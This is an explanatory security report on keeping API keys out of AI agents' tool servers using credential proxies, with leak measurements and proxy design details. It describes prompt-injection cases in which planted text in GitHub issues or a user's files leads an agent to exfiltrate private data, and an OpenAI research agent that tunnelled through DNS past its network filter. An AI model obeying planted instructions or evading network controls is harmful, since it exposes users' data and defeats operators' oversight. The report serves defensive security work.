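# Credential isolation for tool servers: keeping secrets out of processes that AI agents can influence

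## What is a tool server, and who can influence it?

Credential isolation is a security practice for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. An agent that reads a company's bug tracker or sends its email needs access to an account on that service, usually through a secret key or token. The tool server, a process that offers tools to the agent and calls outside services on its behalf, normally holds this secret. Credential isolation moves the secret into a separate process, the credential proxy, which adds it to outgoing requests. The tool server can then use the account without having a copy of the secret that could leak.

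Whether this is worth the trouble depends on who can influence the tool server, and how deeply.

The usual standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It defines how agents find and call a server's tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. Automated builds account for some of these downloads, so the number of users is hard to estimate, but the protocol is clearly widely used. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in the protocol. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The client is a component inside the host that manages connections to servers. The server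 is an independent process at the other end of a connection. The host, client and model together make up the agent.

### One call, from question to answer

Our running example is the tool that reads issues in the MCP server published by GitHub, the code-hosting site. An issue is a bug report or request attached to a code repository. On a public repository, almost anyone with an account can file one.

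Suppose a developer asks an assistant what issue 42 in the billing repository is about. The client has already asked the server for its list of tools, and the host has put each tool's name, description and expected inputs in front of the model. One of them is `issue_read`. In the server's README, GitHub (2026) lists its required inputs: the repository's owner, its name, the issue number, and a method, which selects the issue itself, its comments, its sub-issues or its labels. The model picks the tool and fills in the inputs. The client wraps the result in a JSON-RPC message, a plain text format for asking another program to run a named function. Simplified, it looks like this:

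```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_read",
            "arguments": {"method": "get", "owner": "example-org",
                          "repo": "billing", "issue_number": 42}}}
```

The tool server reads the message, builds a web request to GitHub's API (its interface for programs) and adds the developer's access token to the request's `Authorization` header. GitHub checks the token and returns the issue. The server passes the issue's text to the client, the host adds it to what the model has read so far, and the model either answers the developer or requests another tool call.

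In this exchange, the server sends the token only to GitHub, so the model normally never receives it. The model does receive the text of the issue, largely as the person who filed it wrote it.

### Subprocess or network service

There are two standard ways to run the server. In the older one, stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over its standard input and output (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the protocol's designers originally had this case in mind, with one desktop application and one local process. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a stdio server should skip the protocol's login procedure and take its credentials from the environment.

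"The environment" here means environment variables, named values that a process receives from its parent at launch. Any code inside the process can read them. For example, GitHub's instructions use a configuration entry that makes the host start the server in a Docker container, which packages the server and partly isolates it, and pass the token in a variable called `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN`. Some hosts cannot fill in that variable from elsewhere, and GitHub notes that their users have to write the token into the configuration file itself.

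The server can instead run as a network service that clients reach over HTTP. GitHub hosts such a version and recommends it partly because users sign in once and have no token to look after. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a service that has it should follow OAuth, the login standard described below. The client then sends a token with every request, and the server must accept only tokens meant for it and must not pass any others along.

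Because of that last rule, a remote server that calls another company's API cannot forward the token it got from the client, so it needs a second credential of its own. Zhou and colleagues found this double role in 81 of the 119 servers whose login flow they could test from end to end. They had narrowed those 119 down from 2,428 servers with OAuth, so the share is a rough guide at best. Moving the server off the developer's laptop leaves the problem in place, because the secrets are then in a process that somebody else runs.

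The same researchers looked at how 7,973 live remote servers check their callers. About 41% did not check at all, 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on a fixed token or key. These figures cover only the connection between agent and server, not the credentials the server holds for the services behind it. But if a server does not check its callers, anyone who can reach it can use its access to those services without stealing a key. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one that its owner had meant for internal use let any caller query more than 5,000 customer records.

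### Keys, tokens and the bearer property

An API key is a string that a service issues to a customer or a program and checks on each request. Many keys have no expiry date.

A personal access token does the same job for an individual's account. The user creates it in the account settings and pastes it into any program that needs it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* compares these tokens to passwords, and the older "classic" kind can access every repository in the organisations its owner has access to, plus the owner's personal repositories. Scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token, limit what it can do, but the classic scopes are coarse. In GitHub's list of tools, `issue_read` and `merge_pull_request`, which merges code changes, both require the scope `repo`. A classic token with the scope listed for reading issue 42 can therefore also be used to change the code.

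When a user approves an application's request on the service's own login page, an authorization server issues the application an OAuth access token, with scopes and usually an expiry time. The application never learns the user's password. It may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

In ordinary use, all three are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines an OAuth bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. When the request for issue 42 arrives, GitHub looks up the string in the header to find whose it is. Nothing else in the request proves which program sent it, so a copy on a stranger's machine works as well as the original until the token expires or someone revokes it.

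Restrictions inside the tool server therefore do not restrict the token itself. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that leaves out every tool that writes. Since January, it has also hidden tools that a classic token's scopes do not permit (GitHub, 2026). Both are sensible ways to limit which tools the model can call, but someone who has copied the token can call GitHub's API directly, where neither setting applies.

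### Ways to influence the server process

The most ordinary way to influence a tool server is through its tool arguments. The model writes them, so anyone who steers the model can influence them too. Even `issue_read` can be misused, because its owner and repository fields are free text, and a steered agent can fill in the name of a private repository that the developer never mentioned. The risk is much greater if the server's code carelessly pastes an argument into a system command, because a crafted argument can then run commands of the attacker's choosing. This flaw is called command injection, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes it among its 38 classes of threat to MCP systems. The documented case it cites affected clients instead of servers. Through a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a popular connection package, malicious servers could run commands on the client's machine.

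Then there is the content the server fetches. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and an issue on a public repository is an easy place to leave some. The server delivers the text faithfully, the model takes it for part of its task, and the next tool call is the attacker's. As Shen and colleagues put the underlying problem, the model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands. They recount an incident from 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. An assistant with a GitHub reading tool processed one of them, and the text redirected it to send out data from private repositories. Their account is second-hand and rests on a published security advisory, but the mechanism needs no bug in the tool server. Every component did what its programmers intended. (Fetched content can also attack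 the server without the model's help, if the code that parses it has a flaw. That is an older and better understood kind of problem.)

A less obvious way to influence a tool server is through its configuration file. A coding agent can usually write to the project folder, which may contain that file; GitHub suggests `.vscode/mcp.json` as one location. The file specifies the command that starts the server and the variables it receives, so anyone who can edit it can influence which program runs at the next launch and which host receives the token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers startup commands that an attacker plants in a client's configuration, and requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command and ask for approval first. An edit that the agent makes during other work may never trigger that dialog.

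Many agents also run code, such as shell commands, test suites and scripts they have just written. If that code runs in the same container as the tool server, the operating system will often let it read the server's environment variables or memory, particularly when both run under the same user account. The token is then exposed even if the tool server's code has no flaws.

Unlike the routes above, a malicious or compromised dependency can influence a tool server without going through the agent, even if the model behaves perfectly. A tool server is an ordinary software package built on many others, and code in any of them runs inside the server's process from the moment it starts, with the same view of the environment as the code the operator meant to install. Checking the package once only partly addresses this, because servers get updates. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context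 Protocol (MCP)*, place code verification in the phase when the operator sets up the server, but Shen and colleagues list a server that passes an audit and later changes its behaviour as a separate threat.

### Three attacker positions

These routes leave an attacker in one of three positions, and the value of hiding a key is different in each.

With *text control*, the attacker can put text in front of the model but cannot run code. Hiding the key from the model helps because the model cannot repeat a key it has never read in an answer or paste it into another tool's arguments. But GitHub's server already hides the token from the model, and the attack on private repositories still works because the attacker only needs the agent to use the token, not see it. Hiding the key from the server process as well helps if a tool can be made to reveal what the process holds, for instance in an error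 message or by reading files. It adds no protection against misuse of tools that work as designed.

An attacker who initially controls only text may be able to run code if the agent can run shell commands alongside the tool server or the server has a command injection flaw. Planning only for the attacker's initial level of control would therefore be a mistake.

With *process control*, the attacker's code runs in the server process, or close enough to read its memory and environment. An attacker who compromises a dependency starts in this position. Hiding the key from the model is useless here, because the code can read the variable directly. If the key is kept out of the process, the attacker can still send harmful requests through the credential proxy while the code runs, but cannot copy the key. That access ends when the operator shuts the server down, whereas a copied personal access token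 would keep working from anywhere until somebody noticed and revoked it. This position is the main reason for credential isolation. Zhou and colleagues assume that the remote server and the user's device are not compromised, which is reasonable for a study of logins, but a hijacked server would still hold its keys even if every flaw they found were fixed.

*Machine control* means administrator rights over the whole computer, including every process and file on it. Hiding the key from the model does not protect it from an attacker with these rights. Hiding it from the server process does not help either if the credential proxy runs on the same machine, because the attacker can read the proxy's memory. If the proxy runs on another machine, the attacker can still use the key but cannot copy it.

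The difference between the last two positions depends on the deployment. An attacker who controls a hosted server in its own locked-down container may gain very little beyond the process. A stdio server on a developer's laptop runs with the same privileges as the client that launched it unless someone has sandboxed it, and the MCP guidance calls for clients to warn users about this. Code in an unsandboxed server can typically read the developer's other files, including any configuration files that contain tokens. On a laptop, then, controlling the process is close to controlling the machine, and the attacker could also reach a proxy running under the same user account.

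## How do secrets get out of tool servers?

Many leaks begin when someone sets up a tool server and writes the API key into its configuration file. If another program, another user or anyone on the internet can later read that file, they can get the key without attacking the server itself.

The first entry in OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks still in beta, is "Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure". It covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets left in the model's memory or in protocol logs. Attackers may retrieve these through prompt injection, a compromised context or debug traces. The list contains no measurements, and most of those available come from security companies that sell products to address the problem.

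### Configuration files

The security firm Trail of Bits found in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that the official MCP servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps got their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which hosts often fill in from a plain-text configuration file. On macOS, Claude Desktop created this file with permissions that let any user or program on the machine read it. An attacker then only needs a way to read the file, such as malware that searches the usual folders, a flaw in unrelated software, an account on the same computer, or a backup in badly protected cloud storage. Trail of Bits looked at only a handful of products, so its post doesn't show how common the practice is. Stricter permissions would keep out other users, but not malware running under the developer's own account.

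Configuration files also end up in public repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (September 2026), the security company Hush Security searched GitHub for the configuration filenames of major coding agents and analysed about 82,000 files. It looked at "credential slots", the environment values and authentication headers where a key would go, and found the secret itself hardcoded in 12% of them. A safer slot would contain a reference to an environment variable or a secret manager, or make the client ask the user for the secret.

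The 12% is a share of slots, so the share of files or servers that expose a key may differ. Hush recognised secrets by the formats of known providers and by Shannon entropy, a measure of how random a string looks. But 55% of the hardcoded secrets had no recognisable format, and for those it relied on clues such as the variable's name and the string's length. Hush did not try to log in with any of the secrets, so some may no longer work. According to Help Net Security, Hush treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search covers only each repository's default branch, leaves out forks (copies under another account) and limits the results per query. That is reasonable for the number of exposed secrets, but the 12% share could be too high or too low.

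Another vendor, GitGuardian, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, still worked. The real number of working secrets is probably higher, because GitGuardian cannot verify every kind automatically. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put the key directly in the configuration file.

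How much a stranger can do with such a key depends on its scope and lifetime. Help Net Security reports that 53% of the hardcoded credentials whose scope Hush classified gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the hardcoded credentials with a defined expiry policy, 80% do not expire by default, though some owners may have set an expiry date. Of all the hardcoded credentials, 24% were of types that are both broad in scope and non-expiring by design.

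Deleting the key from the file does not end the exposure, because Git, the system that tracks changes in these repositories, keeps earlier versions. Hush checked up to seven revisions of each of 7,681 configurations with credentials. In 243 of them, about 3%, a secret removed from the current file was still readable in an older version. The owner has to revoke or replace the key at the service that issued it, and many owners never do. When GitGuardian retested credentials of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

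### Environment variables and memory

Developers who keep the key out of the configuration file usually put it in an environment variable some other way, so the tool server still gets a copy.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, estimated how MCP servers handle credentials. Skverer's team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README, which usually explains how to set up the software. The model classified 88% of the servers as needing credentials. About 53% rely on static API keys or access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. For API keys, 79% of servers take them from environment variables.

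These numbers are rough. The model did not analyze the servers' code, and it classed 26% of them as "unknown" even though their READMEs mentioned credentials. Skverer himself doubts the 88%. His team also found that about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably rest on fewer than the 5,200 servers in the headline. The sample leans towards popular projects, and Astrix has a commercial interest because it sells software for managing agents' credentials. The ranking, with static keys far ahead of OAuth, is more trustworthy than any single percentage. It covers how servers log in to the services behind them, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured how agents log in to servers.

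Alongside the study, Astrix released MCP Secret Wrapper, which fetches the secret from a vault (a dedicated store for secrets) and starts the tool server with the secret in its environment variables. This keeps the secret out of the configuration file and lets the owner have the vault replace it on a schedule, but any code inside the server process can still read it. Skverer's claim that the wrapper ensures no exposed secrets exist on the machine is therefore too strong. The encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS, which Trail of Bits recommends, also protect a secret only until the server fetches it.

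An attacker may not need to run code in the process to get its secrets. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by the security company Trend Micro, cites the company's earlier research on software teams, which found secrets exposed through logs and memory dumps. A memory dump is a copy of a process's memory written to disk, for instance after a crash, and it can contain any secrets the process held at the time.

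Shai-Hulud 2, an attack on the software supply chain, gives some idea of how much an intruder can collect across many machines. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 compromised machines and counted 33,185 different secrets. About 59% of the machines were CI/CD runners, which build, test and release software automatically, so the problem is not limited to developers' laptops. The count covers secrets of every kind, and GitGuardian does not separate out those that belonged to tool servers.

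### Logs and tool output

A key can also leak into the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next step. Sometimes the user puts it there. Trail of Bits describes a wrapper, Superargs, that has people type credentials into the chat so the model can pass them to the server. A malicious server may then be able to steal the key from the conversation. Hosts also save conversations to disk, and Cursor and Windsurf stored these logs where every user on the machine could read them.

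A community-built server for the design tool Figma had both problems. It let users set their token through a tool call, then wrote the token to a file that other users of the machine could read. Depending on the machine's settings, those users could also change the file. An attacker could then replace the token with one for their own account, and the victim would unknowingly save confidential designs there.

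The best evidence on software that accidentally prints keys comes from agent skills rather than tool servers. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. The agent runs the scripts as commands on the user's machine, and whatever they print goes into the model's context. If a developer forgets to remove a debugging line that prints an access token, the model reads the token, and an attacker who can get text into the context can ask the model for it.

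Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They used keyword searches and an analysis of the code and instructions to narrow these down to 3,156 candidates. Using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they ran each candidate in a sandbox stocked with fake keys, three times in normal use and three times with an attacker's instructions hidden in the material the skill processed. They then reviewed the 1,427 suspicious cases by hand and found 520 affected skills, 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

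Debug logging accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness, which is the 73.5% of vulnerabilities reported in the paper's abstract. The share falls to 59% when issues from malicious skills are included. The 1,007 issues were spread over 352 skills, or about 2% of the sample.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found a much lower rate. They scanned the code of all 48,682 skills in another registry, ClawHub, without running it. The scan flagged 433 skills in which a credential seemed to reach a print statement. The researchers read the code of all 433 and found that only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a server address, the name of a credential or a masked preview. The scan also flagged 2,075 less certain cases. A sample of 100 of these contained six real leaks, which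 suggests about 125 more (60 to 260, given the sample size). The total is roughly 150 skills, or 0.3% of the registry.

Part of the gap between 2% and 0.3% may reflect differences between the registries. The methods differ too. Running a skill can reveal secrets that exist only at run time, such as a token it obtains by logging in, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach misses these. Their code analysis also covered only Python and JavaScript.

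The two teams also used different criteria. Li and colleagues accepted a case only if the skill's own code printed a genuine secret. Chen and colleagues also classed a skill as vulnerable if it behaved well in normal use but leaked a fake key in at least one of the three runs under attack. These make up 237 of their 437 careless skills. The sandbox had fake keys in its environment variables, and Claude Code can run commands that read them, so some of these leaks may be due to the agent rather than the skill. Running both methods on the same skills would settle how much this matters.

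Neither rate carries over to tool servers. A stdio server uses its standard output for protocol messages, so a stray debug line there is more likely to cause an error or end up in a log than to reach the model. The model does receive the result of each call, including error messages. These can contain a key, for example if the server returns a failed request in full with its `Authorization` header.

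Both teams recommend that agent software remove secrets from output before the model sees it, and Chen and colleagues suggest looking for recognised credential patterns. That filter would catch an OpenAI or AWS key, but it would probably miss many other secrets, because more than half of the hardcoded secrets in the Hush data had no recognisable format. It is safer to keep secrets out of the process that produces the output.

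### Attacks on the server's code

Akamai, a security and cloud company, presented a review of about 300 official MCP servers in 2026. Its researchers used an AI-supported tool to look at how the servers communicate with the systems behind them, and they describe flaws in three:

- The server for Apache Doris, a database, did not check the field for the database's name. An attacker could put SQL, the language of database queries, into that field, and the server would add it to the front of the real query. This class of flaw is called SQL injection. Apache issued a patch in December 2025.
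- The server for Apache Pinot, another database, required no login when it ran over HTTP. It checked only that a query began with the word `SELECT`, so anyone who could reach it could query any table. StarTree, the company behind this server, added a login option in October 2025, but according to Akamai the query flaw is still in the code.
- One component of Alibaba's server for its RDS database service also required no login, and could reveal table names and structures to anyone who asked. Alibaba decided not to fix it.

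Akamai calls the three representative of a broader problem. It may be right, but three examples out of 300 do not give a rate.

In Akamai's description of the three cases, the attacker never obtains the server's database password. The attacker does not need it, because the server carries out the attacker's request with its own access. Hiding the password from the server would therefore have changed little in these cases.

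The password or key itself is at risk when an attacker can run commands. Li and colleagues' ClawHub study confirmed 315 skills in which input from the agent can reach code that executes it. Of the 264 they examined more closely, 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code, so a single injected command could send the secret out.

The researchers also tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent based on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. The agent executed the attacker's command in 97 cases. In 95 of those, it had pasted the attacker's text into its own command line, and the shell ran it before the skill started, so repairing the skill would not have helped. A tool server receives its arguments in a protocol message instead of on a command line, so this path does not directly apply to it. However, a shell on the same machine is still a way to reach the tool server's keys.

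In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* made a much larger claim about how hosts launch stdio servers. Anthropic's official development kits take a command from the configuration and run it. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that lets users configure their own MCP server. Any operating-system command entered in that configuration ran on the machine hosting the application, even if no MCP server started. The researchers say they ran commands on six production platforms. They report more than 150 million downloads of affected software and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

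Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the design. It told OX, in a statement that ITPro quotes, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". It reasoned that the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. It has since updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, and it holds developers responsible for securing their own code.

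Launching a local program means running a command, so a command in the configuration is not a flaw in itself. An attack requires outside input to reach the configuration, and OX Security advises developers to block such input or limit it to trusted, pre-configured commands. "Up to 200,000" is therefore best read as an upper limit on the installations that might let such input through. But Anthropic's answer applies only to programs that ask the user before running a command. A web application that accepts a server configuration from its visitors may have no such step. In the code editor Windsurf, OX found that prompt injection could lead to commands running without any action by the user.

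An attacker who succeeds this way may get more than one key. The command runs with the rights of the program that launches the servers, and that program often holds all their keys because it sets their environment variables. Running each tool server in its own container would not protect those keys.

### Which routes a credential proxy closes

With a credential proxy, the tool server's configuration can contain a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. Someone who copies the placeholder from a file, a log or the server's memory cannot use it at the outside service. How much this helps depends on how the secret would have leaked. The proxy still needs access to the real key, so its files, logs and memory need at least as much protection as the tool server's did.

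| Leak route | Example | Does a credential proxy close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Hardcoded keys in 12% of credential slots on public GitHub (Help Net Security, on Hush's data) | Yes, if the real key is only in the proxy's own store and the tool server cannot read that store |
| Repository history | Deleted secrets still readable in 243 of 7,681 configurations (Help Net Security, on Hush's data) | Only for new keys; the owner has to revoke those already committed |
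| Log | Keys typed into a chat and saved in readable conversation logs (Trail of Bits) | Mostly; the server has no key to log, but users can still type one into the chat, and a careless proxy can log it too |
| Tool output | Debug lines that print tokens, in about 2% of skills (Chen and colleagues) or 0.3% (Li and colleagues) | Yes for the proxy's key, unless the outside service repeats it in a reply; no for other secrets in the data the tool fetches |
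| Process memory | Environment variables that injected code can read; memory dumps (Trend Micro) | Yes against an attacker who controls only the tool server's process; no against one who controls the machine where the proxy runs |

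## How can a proxy authenticate a call without giving away the key?

GitHub checks that the request for issue 42 carries a valid token, not which program added it. A credential proxy between the tool server and GitHub can therefore add the token after the request has left the tool server. This step is called credential injection.

In this arrangement the variable `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN` holds only a placeholder. The tool server treats it like a real token and sends this request, slightly simplified:

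```
GET /repos/example-org/billing/issues/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-gh-7c1e
```

The proxy sends this one on to GitHub:

```
GET /repos/example-org/billing/issues/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer the-developers-real-token
```

Only the last line differs. Most of the proxy's work lies in deciding whether it may change that line.

### One request through the proxy

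The tool server could also send no key at all. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a credential proxy from their own company, Corvic AI. Their test program called GitHub's API through it without an `Authorization` header, and GitHub responded as if the program had logged in. Placeholders are for software that refuses to start without a key. Some programs also check the key's format, and Docker's *Manage credentials* gives this as a reason to use a custom placeholder. Any code that can reach the proxy can send the placeholder and have the proxy swap it for the real key.

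A proxy that serves several tool servers first has to identify the caller. The secrets-management company Infisical has each agent attach a short-lived token to its requests, and the proxy returns HTTP 407 (Proxy Authentication Required) if the token is missing or invalid. The token doesn't give access to read secrets, but it is a bearer credential, so hostile code running beside the agent can copy and use it. Infisical therefore advises operators to let only the machines that run agents reach the proxy's port.

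*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), a runtime for coding agents, gives each sandbox its own connection point and uses it to identify the caller, so claiming another identity in a header has no effect. On Linux, sandboxes can see each other's connection points, so the design also adds a random token for each sandbox.

Next, the proxy checks whether the request is going to the service configured for the secret, and attaches the secret only if it is. Without this rule, called origin binding, an attacker who controlled the tool server could send the placeholder to their own server, and the proxy would deliver the real key there.

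Products differ in how widely they bind a secret to hosts. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), an open-source system that runs each agent job in a small virtual machine, binds a secret to exact hostnames and allows no wildcards. Docker's built-in GitHub entry covers six domains, including the one where users publish text snippets. A wider binding is more convenient when a service is spread over many hosts, but each extra host also receives the key.

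The client names the host when it asks the proxy for a connection and again when it starts TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. An attacker can make the two names differ, so Ghosh's proxy forwards nothing unless they match. The network address behind a name can also change, so the proxy looks it up only once, checks it, and connects to that address.

The proxy must also handle any authorization header the caller supplies. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack, reported by outsiders, on Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that ran in a virtual machine. The machine's proxy allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com` because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The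 proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine.

Docker's proxy overwrites the header instead of rejecting the request. With overwriting, the same upload would have gone to the user's own account, where the attacker could not read it. Rejecting the request is better because it also stops the upload and gives the operator something to investigate. Either way, the proxy has to cover every place where the service accepts a key, since some services read `x-api-key` rather than `Authorization`.

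The proxy should add the real token only in one specified header. A proxy that replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared could obey origin binding and still leak the key. An attacker could make the agent post the placeholder as a comment on a public GitHub issue. The request would go to GitHub, as origin binding requires, and GitHub would publish the developer's token. Ghosh's proxy blocks any request that has the placeholder outside its assigned header. Docker's proxy leaves the placeholder unchanged there, so the comment would contain only the placeholder.

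The proxy then opens its own TLS connection to GitHub, checks GitHub's certificate and forwards the request. Docker adds credentials only to HTTPS requests. Infisical's proxy also adds them to plain HTTP requests, which some internal services need. Infisical tells operators to keep those services inside the same trusted network.

GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy, which can search it for the secret in case the service has repeated the request's headers, for instance in an error message. Docker's proxy does this for custom secrets, which users bind to a host themselves. It searches for the original value and three common encodings, but Docker warns that it would miss a secret split across several fields. The proxy must be able to read a reply to search it, so Ghosh's proxy requests uncompressed replies, and Docker's returns an error in place of any reply in an encoding it doesn't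 support.

Finally, the proxy logs the event. Ghosh's proxy records the secret's name and the host on each use, but never the secret's value. In ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial in which an agent looks up a fact in a mock wiki, the proxy logs that it added an `Authorization` header for `wiki.local`, and the wiki logs a request with a token that the agent's container never held. Web addresses can contain secrets too, and Kenney and colleagues recommend removing these from logs, along with cookies and authorization headers.

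### Three ways to route traffic through the proxy

The proxy can do all this only if it can read the request. HTTPS is meant to prevent that by using TLS to encrypt everything between the client and the service. Each way of routing traffic handles this problem differently.

The simplest method is to change the client's base URL, the address at the start of every request, so that the tool server sends requests to the proxy as if it were the service. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, does this with a sidecar, a companion container that runs beside the main one and holds the secrets. The agent sends its Anthropic API requests to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards them to `api.anthropic.com`. Because the client connects directly to the proxy, there is no need to intercept an encrypted connection or install a certificate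 for someone else's domain.

However, this works only if the client has a separate address setting for each service. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting in Claude Code covers only calls to the model. A client can also bypass the proxy by following a link in a reply. GitHub's replies contain full web addresses, such as the one for the next page of results, and a client that follows one goes straight to GitHub without a valid key.

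The second way is to set a proxy address. Many programs read the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` and send their web traffic to the address in them. For an HTTPS request, the program opens a tunnel to the service through the proxy and then starts TLS inside it. The proxy can read the hostname but not the headers, so it cannot add anything to them.

In TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the tunnel's traffic by posing as the service. It creates a certificate for `api.github.com` and signs it with the key of its own certificate authority. If the tool server trusts that authority, it accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection with the proxy as though the proxy were GitHub. The proxy decrypts the request, changes the header, and sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

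Infisical's launcher sets six environment variables to make programs trust the authority, because Node.js, Python's Requests library, curl, Git and others each look for trusted certificates in a different place. Its proxy creates a certificate for each host that lasts 24 hours, and the root key at the top of their signing chain never leaves Infisical's server.

*Connection Escrow* (2026) objects that an intercepting proxy holds a key, can read all the plain text and breaks end-to-end encryption. It proposes reading each request inside the agent's own process, just before the TLS library encrypts it, and holding the connection until a separate checker approves. The agent then receives the real service's certificate intact. This is enough to allow or refuse a request, but a credential proxy has to change the request by inserting the real key. Copying the plain text does not do that, and inserting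 the key at that point would put it back in the agent's process, which it is meant to stay out of.

A proxy can at least limit which connections it intercepts. Ghosh's proxy normally decrypts only HTTPS connections to hosts that have a configured secret. Its certificate authority is valid only for those hosts, so someone who stole the authority's key could not use it to impersonate, say, the user's bank.

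The third way is to redirect traffic at the network layer. The operating system or the virtual network sends outgoing connections to the proxy, whatever address the program asked for. In *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, Loganathan (2026) explains that this method was chosen because agents run code that nobody has reviewed, and not all of it uses `HTTP_PROXY`. He calls the result completely transparent to that code. The routing is transparent, but redirection does not decrypt the traffic. As Anthropic's guide points out, the proxy still has to intercept TLS, and programs still have to trust its certificate.

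The base URL is the best choice for a tool server that calls one service and lets its operator set the address. An agent that runs arbitrary programs needs one of the other two options.

### Code that ignores the proxy setting

Programs can ignore a proxy address set in an environment variable. Node.js's `fetch()` function does so by default, and anyone using curl can turn the proxy off with a command-line option. If a non-malicious program ignores the setting, its request reaches the service with a placeholder or no key, so the login fails and the operator will eventually notice.

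Hostile code can't get the key by bypassing the proxy. In ZenML's tutorial, the agent's container can reach the wiki directly, but the wiki returns a 401 error because only the proxy can supply the token. Hostile code can still bypass the proxy to send files to any server on the internet, or to upload them to GitHub with the attacker's own token. The proxy doesn't block or log these requests because it never receives them.

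An egress allowlist closes this gap by blocking a process from connecting to any outside destination not on the list. Something outside the process has to enforce it. The strictest list for a tool server has one entry, the proxy. On macOS, a kernel rule in Zhao's sandbox permits outgoing connections only to the local port where that sandbox's proxy listens. A program that runs curl without the proxy gets the error "Operation not permitted". Ghosh's virtual machines have no network card, only a few direct channels to the host.

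The proxy then needs its own list of allowed hosts. By default, Infisical's proxy forwards requests to unknown hosts unchanged, because agents have to read documentation and install packages. A hijacked tool server can therefore still send stolen data anywhere, even if the network only lets it connect through the proxy. Operators can configure the proxy to block unknown hosts instead, which is the default for the *Credential proxy* in fnox, a command-line tool for developers.

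Data can leave through the domain name system (DNS) as well as through web requests. To find a server's address, a program sends the server's name to DNS, and that name can carry data to whoever runs the domain's name servers. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which its network filter did not cover. In Ghosh's design, the proxy makes all DNS lookups instead of the virtual machine, and it looks up a name that is not on its list only after a person has approved the connection.

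### Three properties to test

An operator can check much of this from inside the sandbox, without access to the proxy. Kenney and colleagues define and test these properties:

- **The server cannot observe the secret.** Code running where the tool server runs finds no trace of the secret in its environment variables, its files or the requests it prepares.
- **The secret goes only to its configured origin.** This is origin binding. Testing it takes a call that should succeed as well as calls that should not carry the secret, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass the second half on its own.
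- **The server has no other identity that would serve instead.** On a rented cloud machine, for example, any program can often ask a special local address, the metadata service, for credentials to the machine's own cloud account. An attacker who can do that may not need the proxy's secrets.

They ran their tests on 27 September 2026. For the first property, they searched 20 environment variables and 12 usual locations for credential files, and found nothing. For the second, they called GitHub, which accepted the request. They then called "echo services", websites that return whatever request they receive, and none of the echoes contained an authorization header. A call to OpenAI's API failed, as it should have, because there was no key for it. For the third, they tried to reach the metadata services of Google's and Amazon's clouds, and both attempts timed out.

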